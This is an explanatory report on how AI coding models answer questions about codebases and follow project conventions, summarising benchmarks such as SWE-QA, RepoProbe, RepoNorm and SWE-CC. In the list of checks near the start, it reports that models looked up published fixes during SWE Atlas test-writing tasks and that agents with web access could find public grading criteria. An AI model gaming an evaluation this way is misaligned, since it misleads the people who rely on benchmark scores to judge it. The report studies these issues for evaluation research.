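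3. **What counts as a pass.** The score may give partial credit or require every criterion. It may also be an average of single runs, the share passed at least once, or the share passed every time.

4. **Questions and runs.** With 124 questions and three runs each, treat a gap of less than about five points as a tie, and be cautious about anything under ten. Extra runs reduce the luck in each answer but don't make up for having few questions.

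5. **Harness and limits.** Look for the name of the harness, the tools it provides, and the limits on steps and time. Check whether older models had the same limits.

6. **Effort and cost.** See whether the score is for a setting that you would actually pay for, and whether the cost covers these questions or a wider set of tasks.

7. **Refusals.** Look for the refusal rate, and find out whether a refusal scored zero or another model took over.

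8. **Internet access.** Scale Labs had to change the SWE Atlas test-writing tasks after models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the published fixes. The criteria for the codebase questions are public too, so an agent with web access could look for them. Artificial Analysis describes checks for this kind of cheating on the other two benchmarks in its index, but none for the codebase questions.

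## Which parts of a codebase models explain well and badly

A system that answers 60% of questions correctly may be reliable on one kind of question and poor on another. Two benchmarks have separate scores for the same 12 intentions, which are finer categories under SWE-QA's four question words. Peng and colleagues averaged the scores of six models from 2025, all running in OpenHands. Lyu and colleagues averaged the scores of five agents, from GPT-4o to DeepSeek V3.2, on SWE-QA-Pro, which uses mostly less-known repositories and drops many questions that models could answer unaided.

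| Question word | Intention | SWE-QA, out of 100 | SWE-QA-Pro, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | All | 69.77 | 36.78 |
| Why | Design rationale | 71.48 | 38.46 |
| Why | Purpose | 70.56 | 37.48 |
| Why | Performance | 67.24 | 35.39 |
| How | All | 69.13 | 38.08 |
| How | Algorithms | 69.76 | 39.67 |
| How | APIs and frameworks | 68.75 | 37.84 |
| How | System design | 68.58 | 36.99 |
| Where | All | 66.76 | 39.97 |
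| Where | Identifiers | 68.70 | 41.73 |
| Where | Features | 66.35 | 40.00 |
| Where | Data and control flow | 65.05 | 36.19 |
| What | All | 65.81 | 36.88 |
| What | Concepts | 68.88 | 37.54 |
| What | Dependencies | 66.57 | 36.75 |
| What | Architecture | 61.84 | 36.52 |

The question words rank differently in the two benchmarks, with "why" questions averaging highest in SWE-QA and lowest in SWE-QA-Pro. But within each of the four question words, the three intentions rank in the same order in both benchmarks, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,300 tries. Some of the gaps are tiny, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the overall pattern is probably real.

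For "how", "where" and "what" questions, models usually do best when a single place in the code contains the answer, such as the steps of an algorithm or the location of a name. They do worst on questions about how data moves or how components fit together. Among "why" questions, they do worst on those about performance, perhaps because the answer depends on what happens when the program runs. Lyu and colleagues' results by topic agree with this, since questions about threads and parallel processes averaged about 33 out of 50, compared with 38 for the whole benchmark.

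### Why "why" questions score well

Peng and colleagues suggest that models do best when the information is already written in plain language, as in a comment or an architectural note. Their scores only partly support this. Comments often state what a function is for, and questions about purpose ranked second of the 12. But comments and documentation also explain what terms mean, and questions about terms scored lower than questions about algorithms, which a reader mostly has to answer by following the code.

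Another possibility is that the judge rewards any sensible reason. A model can write a convincing answer about a particular cache by giving the usual reasons for caching results, without opening the file. The answer may even be correct, since programmers often add caches for those reasons.

Models seem to answer "why" questions partly from general knowledge. These questions scored highest in Zhang and colleagues' closed-book test, where models had no repository to read. Their scores dropped in SWE-QA-Pro, which filtered out questions that were easy to answer from general knowledge. About half of the "why" questions in SWE-QA-Pro also concern performance, which lowers their average. Weighting the intentions equally would bring "why" questions level with "what" questions but leave them about two points behind "where" questions. The scoring may explain some of that gap, because Lyu and colleagues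 require answers to cite files and line numbers, and the answer to a "where" question is a location.

Results from SWE-QA-Pro also suggest that skill at searching a repository matters less for "why" questions than for "where" questions. Llama 3.3, the weakest model, scored no better with the repository than without it. It did best on "why" questions, scoring 26.66, compared with 23.67 on "where" questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, did worst on "why" questions (38.72) and best on "where" questions (42.84). Its lead over Llama was therefore 19 points on "where" questions and 12 on "why" questions.

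Using different judges doesn't settle the matter. In their later work on tree search, Peng and colleagues had three newer models grade answers to the SWE-QA questions. Design rationale again scored highest (70.13) and architecture lowest (61.59), but the new judges used the same reference answers as the earlier ones, and those answers may give reasons that the programmers never had.

The reason for a code change is often recorded outside the code. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes to five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Issues and pull requests more often gave the need behind it and the alternatives developers had considered. No single kind of record consistently covered everything.

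One example is from OkHttp, a library for making web requests. According to the commit message, the project is dropping ALPN, a way for a client and a server to agree on a protocol. A comment in the affected file mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. Two GitHub issues describe the resulting crash, and one also discusses possible workarounds. An agent with only the files could find the comment but would have to guess the rest.

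Models can find the written reasons for a code change when they have the right records. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the documents linked to each change, and it picked out 93% of the sentences that stated a goal, a need or an alternative. But only about half of the sentences it picked were correct.

In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to supply the reasons behind 100 real architecture decisions. About 27% of the models' arguments matched ones that human experts had given. Most of the others still counted as helpful, and no more than about 3% were potentially misleading. The models would therefore score much higher if judged on whether their reasons were good than on whether they matched the experts' reasons.

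Researchers could test whether models score well on "why" questions because they find written reasons or because the judge rewards plausible ones. They could start with decisions for which developers recorded their reasons. A model would answer each question twice, once with the comment or document that gives the reason and once with it deleted. One grader would check whether the answer contains the recorded reason, and another would use SWE-QA's normal judging prompt with a reference answer drafted from the code. If models score well because they find written reasons, both scores should fall after the deletion. If the judge rewards plausible reasons, the first score should fall and the second should hardly change.

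Peng and colleagues could check this more easily by breaking down their existing direct-prompting scores by question word. If "why" questions score higher by the same margin when the model has no access to the repository, comments in the repository can't be the cause.

### Clear answers that are incomplete or wrong

*RepoProbe* avoids part of this problem because its reference answers come from people who replied to real questions. It started with 5,233 answered discussions from popular projects created since January 2024, which automatic filters reduced to 1,107 candidates. Experts kept 500 of these and discarded the rest, mostly because answering them didn't require the repository.

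The benchmark tests 20 models, the newest from early 2026. All of them ran in Claude Code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged their answers. The benchmark didn't test the models without the repository, so some answers may still come from memory. Models released in 2026 could easily have seen projects from 2024 in training.

The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Clarity | Full marks |
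|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 84.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 79.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 85.6 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 27.2 |
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 72.2 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1 | 52.2 | 70.9 | 21.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 71.1 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.3 | 26.1 | 39.3 | 5.6 |

"Knowledge" is the average share of the nine points for facts, and "clarity" is the share of answers that earned the tenth point, for clarity and organisation. The overall score is therefore

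0.9 × knowledge + 0.1 × clarity.

For GPT-5.2, this gives 54.3 + 8.5, or about 62.7. About 85% of its answers earned the clarity point (the 84.7), and 26% earned all ten points (the 26.0).

All 20 models score higher on clarity than on knowledge, and *RepoProbe* concludes that models often write well-structured explanations that lack required facts. The size of the gap is not very informative, because the two scores use such different standards. An answer can earn the clarity point by being coherent and free of severe hallucinations, while the fact points require it to match a particular person's reply. Clarity is also hard to grade consistently. When three experts scored 360 answers for Peng and colleagues, their agreement was 0.84 for correctness but only 0.32 for clarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

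Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the share of answers that were clear but lost at least one point for facts, because an answer with full marks must have the clarity point. That share is 84.7 − 26.0 = 58.7% for GPT-5.2 and averages about 49% across the 20 models. Clear writing is therefore a poor sign that an answer is complete, although some of these answers were probably fine, since the accepted reply may be only one of several good solutions.

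### Architecture, languages and projects

Models scored low on questions about architecture (how a program is organised) in SWE-QA, but such questions had the highest average of three categories in *RepoProbe*. The average was 53.8% for architecture, 52.3% for business logic (what the program does and how data moves through it) and 51.2% for implementation details. Business logic had the smallest share of answers with full marks, at 15.8%, compared with about 19% for the other two.

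The two benchmarks use the word "architecture" differently. In RepoProbe, it means the repository's structure and the relationships between its modules. One of Peng and colleagues' architecture questions asks about the "semantic relationship" between a time limit set up for a test and a shortcut that several test methods check. A model could fail this question and still give a newcomer a good overview of the project.

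RepoProbe's average scores by programming language range from 57.6% for TypeScript to 38.4% for QML, a language for user interfaces. The average was 56.4% for Java, 53.1% for Python, 48.2% for Rust, 47.4% for C++ and 43.3% for Swift. *RepoProbe* attributes the pattern to models being stronger in mainstream languages. That explanation fits QML's low score, but not Lua's 55.6%, the third highest, or JavaScript's 46.5%, the fourth lowest. With 50 repositories across 15 languages, some languages must have very few projects, so their scores may mostly reflect those projects rather than the language.

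The differences between subject areas are smaller. Security projects averaged 56.0% and cloud tools 55.4%, while data processing got 47.6% and desktop applications 47.3%.

In SWE-QA, repository size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Across all 15 projects, the rank correlation between score and number of files is about −0.49, and between score and lines of code it is almost zero. Flask, a small web framework, had the highest average score, and pylint, which checks Python code for errors, had the lowest. Peng and colleagues see a strong correlation between a repository's complexity and its difficulty, noting that Flask and Requests have fewer than 100 files each and pylint has over 2,000. But pylint's files are short, and it has fewer lines of code than matplotlib, which scored nearly 11 points higher.

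Two projects can also switch order when the questions change. Sphinx scored five points below Xarray in SWE-QA but two points above it in SWE-QA-Pro, which has half the maximum score and only about ten questions per project.

Lyu and colleagues' scores for 48 topics have the same problem, since each topic has only four to nine questions. The topic of authentication systems and cloud services scored 42.99 out of 50, near the top, while the closely related topic of access control and login tokens scored 33.28, near the bottom. Lyu and colleagues also list dependency injection (supplying a component with the other components it needs) as a difficult area, but the topic that includes it scored 39.00, slightly above average.

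### What wrong explanations look like

*RepoProbe* used Gemini 3 Flash to sort low-scoring answers from GPT-5.2, a Claude model and Gemini 3 Pro by type of failure. Only 2% to 6% of the failures were mainly about files or functions that don't exist. In 26% to 43%, the model found real code but misread it, and in 21% to 39%, it gave a vague or incomplete account. In about a fifth, it missed the relevant files. People checked only one category by hand, so these shares are approximate, but they suggest that checking whether the named files exist would catch few wrong answers.

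Lyu and colleagues asked GPT-4o how a library for D-Wave's quantum computers sends its test coverage data, a record of which code the tests ran, to an outside reporting service. The file `.travis.yml` runs the tests and then calls `coveralls` to send the data. GPT-4o missed this file and looked at another configuration file instead. It wrote that it had found no such command and that the upload might happen implicitly. The answer scored 2 out of 10 for correctness and 8 for clarity.

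A model can also find the right code but misstate how its parts work together. Another question was about how Xarray, a Python library for labelled data, stores a map's coordinate system as text. After the first stage of Lyu and colleagues' training, the small Qwen3-8B model named the correct file and both conversion functions, but wrongly described Xarray as storing the result in two formats. The code tries one format and uses the other only if the first is unavailable.

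Developers can notice some errors only by opening the cited file. A draft reference answer by Claude Code correctly said that the operating system, not the library web3.py, produces a "path too long" error. It also named the method that handles the error, but cited lines that deal with error messages in a server's reply. The annotators corrected the line numbers and left the explanation almost unchanged.

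A third kind of answer describes the code correctly but misses the cause of the problem. In one *RepoProbe* example, a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents, wanted a setting for where the program saves its logs. The user was getting a Windows error because the program tried to create a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) without the special permission this requires. GPT-5.2 explained in detail how to add the setting, but the program would still have crashed because it would have tried to create the link in the new location too. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

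GPT-5.2's mistake here was to accept the user's idea of how to fix the problem. *RepoProbe* calls the error "edit bias", the habit of proposing code changes before understanding the program. The label doesn't quite fit, because the maintainer's solution also changes the code.

### Relying on a fluent answer

Studies of related tasks suggest that developers would miss many of these mistakes. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged model-written postconditions, which state what must be true when a function finishes. They were significantly worse at recognising wrong postconditions than correct ones, but highly confident in both cases. Adding comments didn't clearly help, and vague ones may have hurt.

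*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites earlier research in which some programmers checked generated code only by asking the model to explain it. If the model misinterpreted the task, its explanation may repeat the mistake.

Heavy reliance on a model may leave developers less able to spot such problems. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers searched code for planted errors. They worked 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. That last result is a correlation, which may arise because less skilled developers rely on the chat more.

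These experiments involved generated code and assertions, so they don't show how often a wrong answer about a repository leads to a bad change. But a developer who wrongly believes that Xarray stores both coordinate formats might write code that expects the second one, and that code would fail on any file for which Xarray stored only the first.

How much checking an answer needs depends on the question. For a "where" question, a developer can often open the file and see within seconds whether the answer is right. An account of how data moves through the program takes longer to check, because each step could be wrong. For a "why" question, the developer can ask the model for the comment, commit or issue that gives the reason, and treat the answer as a guess if the model can't produce one.

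## Finding a project's conventions and giving them to a model

Every project has conventions, which are its own rules and habits for code, tests and contributions. Learning them is part of understanding a codebase, because maintainers can send back a change that breaks them even when the developer understands what the program does. Contribution guides describe some conventions, but many are unwritten, and a newcomer has to infer those from existing code, tests and reviewers' comments on earlier changes.

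The easiest conventions to follow are formatting rules, such as writing method names in camelCase (`getUserName`). A tool can check these automatically, so a model can run it to detect violations in its code.

Local habits are harder to spot. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes several examples from Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates. Jinja's `min` and `max` functions share a helper function. A maintainer would probably want a similar new function to reuse that helper, but someone who hasn't read `min` and `max` won't know it exists.

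Contribution rules cover what must accompany a change. Jinja's guide requires an entry in the changelog, a file that lists what changed in each version. The program runs the same without the entry, so ordinary tests can't detect that it is missing.

### Asking about a convention

A newcomer might ask, "How are new tests for this module laid out?" A checkable answer would name the folder and file for the new test, the testing tool, and any setup code the neighbouring tests share. It would also cite the guide or existing tests that show this, so a grader could compare each point with the repository.

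The answer also has to get the convention's limits right. He et al. record each convention as a rule, along with the files it applies to, the condition that triggers it, any exceptions and the evidence for it. If a guide includes the rule "For new tests, use pytest", a model that tells a developer to convert all the old tests has applied the rule too broadly, even if it quotes the guide correctly.

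Unwritten conventions need the same care. Suppose a developer asks what a new Jinja filter (a function that transforms a value in a template) should return when its input is empty. Using He and colleagues' analysis, a full answer would contain these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Return Jinja's configured "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result |
| Where it applies | Filters that pick one item from their input, such as `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` |
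| Condition | The input is empty |
| Where it stops | `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns empty text |
| Evidence | The lines in these functions that handle empty input |

Each row could become a rubric criterion.

Existing question sets contain few questions about conventions. None of SWE-QA's 12 intentions, RepoProbe's three categories or SWE Atlas's five covers them, although a few individual questions may touch on them. Even RubberDuckBench, which is based on code review comments, left out those about names and formatting. A model's score on these benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence of whether it could tell a newcomer how to prepare a change. Most of the evidence on conventions comes from studies of code that agents write.

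### What agents copy from nearby code

An agent can follow a convention without being able to state it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four agents add a feature to a small web application. One detail of the feature could be written in two ways, both of which passed the tests. For example, the program could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1".

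The experiment covered six such choices. With no similar code to copy, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing files used the other option, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs.

The agents mostly copied the files closest to the new feature. The feature concerned tasks, and the application had three files for tasks and three for projects. When the two groups differed, the agents followed the task files in 694 of 720 runs. Which task file contained the example could also matter. For one choice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a single example in one task file in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other two.

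Copying the nearest code is a reasonable way to pick up local habits, but it fails when a project is partway through replacing an old pattern and the nearest file still uses it. Zhu and colleagues tested written guidance that contradicted every existing file on two of the choices. A written rule that took priority over existing code worked in 59 of 60 runs. A code example alone worked in 38, and no run succeeded without guidance.

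The code near a change usually contains no trace of a project's contribution rules, so an agent has to look for the guide, and it may not do so. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents given no reminder opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Collecting conventions before the task

He and colleagues' system, RepoNorm, collects a repository's conventions in advance so that any agent can consult them later. It works in four steps:

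1. **Find written rules.** RepoNorm scans guides, settings and automated workflows, and a language model extracts possible rules. Further checks confirm that each quotation exists and that it supports the rule, the files it covers and its condition.
2. **Infer unwritten ones.** A model reads the source code, notes repeated behaviour and proposes a rule. RepoNorm then lists the code that the rule would cover and inspects all or a sample of it for counterexamples. Its first guess about empty input in Jinja covered every filter that reduces a list to one value. `sum` and `join` contradicted this, so it narrowed the rule to filters that pick an item.
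3. **Verify every candidate.** RepoNorm compares each candidate with the current code and, if a question remains, with earlier commits. It then accepts the candidate, rejects it or marks it for review.
4. **Package the accepted rules.** The agent gets a folder of text files organised by the part of the repository that each rule covers, with the conditions and evidence included.

To test the system, He and colleagues built RepoNormBench, a set of 121 coding tasks in 14 versions of six fairly small Python repositories. It has 160 reference conventions, and about eight apply to each task on average. Tests check whether the new feature works, and separate automated checks determine whether the change follows the conventions.

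Each model did every task under three conditions. In the first, it had only the task and the repository. In the second, it also had documentation from CodeWiki, a system that generates explanations of how a repository is organised and works. In the third, it had RepoNorm's package instead of CodeWiki's documentation.

The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all small by current standards. The convention figures in the table are the average percentage of conventions followed per task. "Contribution" covers tests, documentation, changelogs, notes on changes, style and type labels. "Behaviour" covers how the program runs, its public interface, compatibility and dependencies.

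| Model | Measure | Nothing extra | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All conventions | 65.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek | Contribution | 33.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek | Behaviour | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek | Feature works | 59.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen | All conventions | 63.9 | 62.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen | Contribution | 32.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen | Behaviour | 94.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
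| Qwen | Feature works | 44.6 | 44.6 | 52.1 |
| Gemini | All conventions | 57.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini | Contribution | 25.3 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini | Behaviour | 87.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Gemini | Feature works | 30.6 | 37.2 | 36.4 |

The models already followed most conventions about behaviour, so RepoNorm could not help much there. Its main effect was on contribution rules, where He et al. report a relative improvement of 32% to 45%, or 8 to 15 percentage points. Even with RepoNorm, each of the three models followed fewer than half of these rules on average.

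The models also produced working features 6 to 9 percentage points more often with RepoNorm than with nothing extra, but these differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Very few changes both worked and followed every convention. DeepSeek achieved this on 10 of the 121 tasks with RepoNorm and on 4 without it, Qwen on 6 and 3, and Gemini on 2 and 1.

None of the three conditions included an instruction to read the project's contribution guide, which in Jinja states the changelog rule explicitly, so we can't tell how much of the gain a one-line reminder would have achieved without RepoNorm's inference and checking.

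The quality of the packages was mixed. GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of 300 sampled entries correct, and its verdicts usually agreed with those of two human reviewers. However, the packages fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference conventions and partly covered another 28. They still helped, probably because some rules, such as adding a changelog entry, apply to many tasks.

He and colleagues also had a model review the doubtful candidates and accept more of them. The number of fully covered conventions rose to 84, but the share of correct entries fell to 75%. They didn't test these larger packages on the coding tasks. Each would have about 450 entries instead of 140, so an agent might have more trouble finding the ones it needs.

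Preparing a package took about nine minutes on average. The agents used about 34% more tokens and 25% more time with a package than without one.

### What developers write in rules files

Developers can also write down a project's conventions in a context file, which the harness automatically gives to the agent. Common names for this file are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and the Cursor editor has its own rules files. Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied the Cursor rules in 401 open-source repositories. They developed categories by hand, then had a language model label every line.

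| Category | Repositories | Lines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | 89% | 33% | Cache the results of slow operations |
| Project information | 85% | 35% | What a particular folder contains |
| Conventions | 84% | 15% | Which folder new applications go in |
| Instructions for the model | 50% | 8% | Ask questions when the task is unclear |
| Examples | 50% | 9% | A link to a model change |

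Most repositories include some conventions, but these take up less than half as much space as general guidelines. The most common conventions cover code style (65% of repositories), preferred ways to use a language or framework (64%) and file organization (59%). Many of the guidelines are advice any experienced developer already knows, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns". Jiang and Nam also found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates, some of them copied from public templates. A model is unlikely to learn much about a particular project from lines like these.

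A more recent and much larger survey, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), found that 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main folder in October 2026. About 74% of those repositories had rules on code conventions and quality, and 48% had rules on writing tests. These two shares are approximate because language models labeled the topics, and their labels matched a human reviewer's only about half the time.

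Projects sometimes have opposite rules, so a model can't rely on general knowledge. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI system and 3.5% require it. In Zarzycki's survey, 74% of the instructions came without a reason, so a model that can state a convention may still have to guess why it exists.

### Do context files help?

Controlled studies from 2026 disagree, partly because they measure different things.

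Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result on speed in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from 10 repositories, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. The file reduced the median time by 29%, from 98.6 seconds to 70.3, and median output tokens by 17%. They checked that a sample of the changes looked reasonable but didn't test whether the changes were correct.

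Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, did test correctness, using four agents and 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and model-generated files lowered it by 2 points, but neither effect was statistically significant. The developers' files increased the cost by about 19% and the generated ones by 23%, partly because agents ran more tests and read more files. Repository overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

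These cost figures conflict with the savings Lulla and colleagues reported, and the reason isn't clear. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and selected context files that covered certain topics, so their files may have suited the tasks better.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. This is weak evidence that the files don't matter, because the study had at most 17 tasks per agent. Khatri calculated that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

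An AGENTS.md file might save time by alerting a model to slow tests. In Khatri's results, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Only a handful of tasks came from this project, so the effect could be due to chance.

Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, had a model repeatedly revise repository guidance by trying to fix invented bugs with it and rewriting the parts that hadn't helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a small open model fixed 25.5% of the real bugs with no guidance, 28.3% with the first draft and 33.0% with the revised version. The revised guidance led to more usable attempts, but the share of those that were correct stayed at about 59%. Shepard and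 Albrecht limited the model to about 16,000 tokens at a time, so advice on where to look may have helped it more than it would help a current agent.

Except for Lulla and colleagues, these researchers judged context files by whether the code passed its tests, which is a poor measure of how well the files convey conventions. Zhu and colleagues had agents write features in four real repositories, using tests that accepted either of two forms, and counted how often the code both worked and took the requested form. A rule in the context file raised this from 0 of 120 runs to 117. Gloaguen and colleagues saw a similar effect on tool choice. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. A context file may therefore do little to help an agent fix a bug but still be the best way to tell it about an unusual project rule.

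### Written rules that agents ignore

Agents don't always follow the rules they are given. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the context files for 86 tasks, telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

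| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add..." | "Never add... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The wording mattered far more for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 5. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Sonnet 5, so one wording may not suit every model that a project's contributors use. Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one sentence of each type, so some of the differences may come from those particular sentences.

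These rates are much lower than the 117 of 120 in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, and their rules differed in difficulty. Zhu and colleagues' rule applied to a single new feature, while an agent could fail Tsuchida and colleagues' test by forgetting one comment.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents' commits in real projects followed the instructions they were given. They used a language model to write a small checking program for each instruction and could test 2,053 instructions. The agents followed 54.4% of these in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. They followed instructions about the development process at an average rate of 34%, one of the lowest, compared with 64% for instructions about implementation details.

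Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, so the split between "always" and "never" is less sharp than it looks. The checks were also unreliable. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the programs and found that only 71% correctly tested the instruction. Voria and colleagues had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a linter is a tool that checks code style) because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

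## Testing whether models follow and enforce conventions

In Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, models often left out a comment that the context file told them to add. Following a convention is therefore a separate ability from knowing it, and noticing when someone else has broken it is a third ability. Researchers could test all three with Jinja's rule that a change needs a changelog entry.

| Ability | What the model receives | What counts as success |
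|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | A question about how to prepare a new filter | The answer mentions the changelog entry and when the rule applies |
| Following it | A request to write a new filter | The change includes the entry |
| Spotting a breach | Someone else's change, with or without an entry | The model objects only if the entry is missing |

The last test needs correct changes as well as faulty ones, because a model that objected to everything would catch every breach.

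Passing a project's tests doesn't show that a change follows the project's conventions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where an agent fixed a bug and passed the full test suite. The agent's new test used `assertTrue(all(...))`, but Django's guide requires `assertIs` for checking that something is exactly true or false. Python's `all` only returns true or false, so both versions behave the same here and running the tests couldn't reveal the violation.

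### Tests and refactoring in SWE Atlas

Besides its codebase questions, SWE Atlas has 90 tasks where agents write tests and 70 where they refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does).

In a test-writing task, the agent learns which behaviour lacks tests and has to add them. Raghavendra and colleagues run the new tests on the working program, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. Good tests should pass the first run and fail the second. In a task about paperless-ngx, which manages scanned documents, the stub always returned zero. GPT-5.4 tested a case where zero was the right answer, so its tests also passed with the stub.

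A judge model then grades the tests against a rubric. Eight models, all run in mini-SWE-agent, met 78% to 85% of the criteria for project-wide conventions, such as using the project's testing framework. They met only 58% to 69% of the criteria for conventions local to one module, such as reusing its helper functions. An agent can identify the framework from almost any test file, but it has to read the neighbouring tests to learn which helpers they share.

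None of these criteria count towards the final score, which depends on the two test runs, an accurate list of the new tests and whether those tests cover everything the task asked for. The best system in May 2026, GPT-5.4 in Codex, resolved 44.4% of the tasks, a score that doesn't reflect whether it followed conventions.

In the refactoring tasks, most of the rubric counts toward passing. The eight models would pass about 60% to 80% of these tasks on tests alone, but their pass rates on the required criteria were roughly 15 to 40 points lower.

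Conventions explain only part of that gap. The models met 89% to 94% of the criteria for avoiding bad patterns, but only 53% to 75% of those for removing code the refactoring had made obsolete. Siegel also lists missed call sites, which are places that still needed the same edit. Leftover code and missed call sites are mostly signs of unfinished work.

In one task on k6, a load-testing tool, the agent had to replace two methods, `SetMain` and `RunMain`, with a single `RunSourceData` that returns a saved copy when called again with the same input. The instructions explicitly said to remove `SetMain`. Opus 4.7 did all of this. Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but kept both old ones. It also reran the code on every call, so it failed a hidden test in all three runs. If it had fixed only the second mistake, it would probably have passed the tests with the old methods still in place.

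### Checking 823 written policies

Truong and colleagues built SWE-CC, a benchmark that checks contribution policies one at a time. It covers the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from their contributor guides, templates and instruction files. The team kept the 823 that were mandatory, applied to contributors and left evidence that a program could inspect.

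Only 12 of these policies closely resemble one in another project, and some conflict across projects. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one.

The table gives the percentage of applicable policies that agents followed in OpenHands, averaged over four models. In the "link" condition, the prompt included the location of the project's guides and an instruction to read them first. In the "file" condition, the agent had a local file listing all the policies.

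| Category | Policies | Example | Link | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 224 | Describe every public function | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Language and framework style | 163 | Don't raise Python's most general error | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Tests | 160 | Start or end test file names with "test" | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Specialised changes | 107 | Keep data files under about 100 kB | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| Pull requests and releases | 57 | Add a changelog entry | 39.6 | 58.9 |
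| Commits | 40 | Write the subject in the past tense | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| AI assistance | 37 | Disclose which AI tools you used | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Code quality | 35 | Pass the project's style checkers | 41.5 | 54.4 |

Claude also wrote a short program to check each policy. The first part finds whatever the policy applies to, and the second checks whether the agent complied. For example, Django requires commit subject lines to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The program finds every commit the agent made, then checks that the subject line ends with a full stop and that its leading verb either ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms such as "made". If the agent made no commits, the policy doesn't apply and the agent gets no credit for it. The researchers read the verbs in 3,661 commits themselves and agreed with the program 99.6% of the time.

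Other checks are less reliable. Of the 823 checks, 529 only approximate the policy, because the project's wording leaves room for interpretation. Two engineers audited 150 checks and accepted about 87% of them, after weighting for the size of each project. The faulty checks usually applied a policy too widely. Truong and colleagues didn't correct them, but limiting the analysis to the 294 exact checks changes each model's compliance rate by less than five points.

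The agents worked on 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and also had to commit their work and write a pull request. The models were mostly cheaper ones, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When given a link to the guides, the agents fixed the bug in 75% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and harness, but broke 43.1% of the applicable policies.

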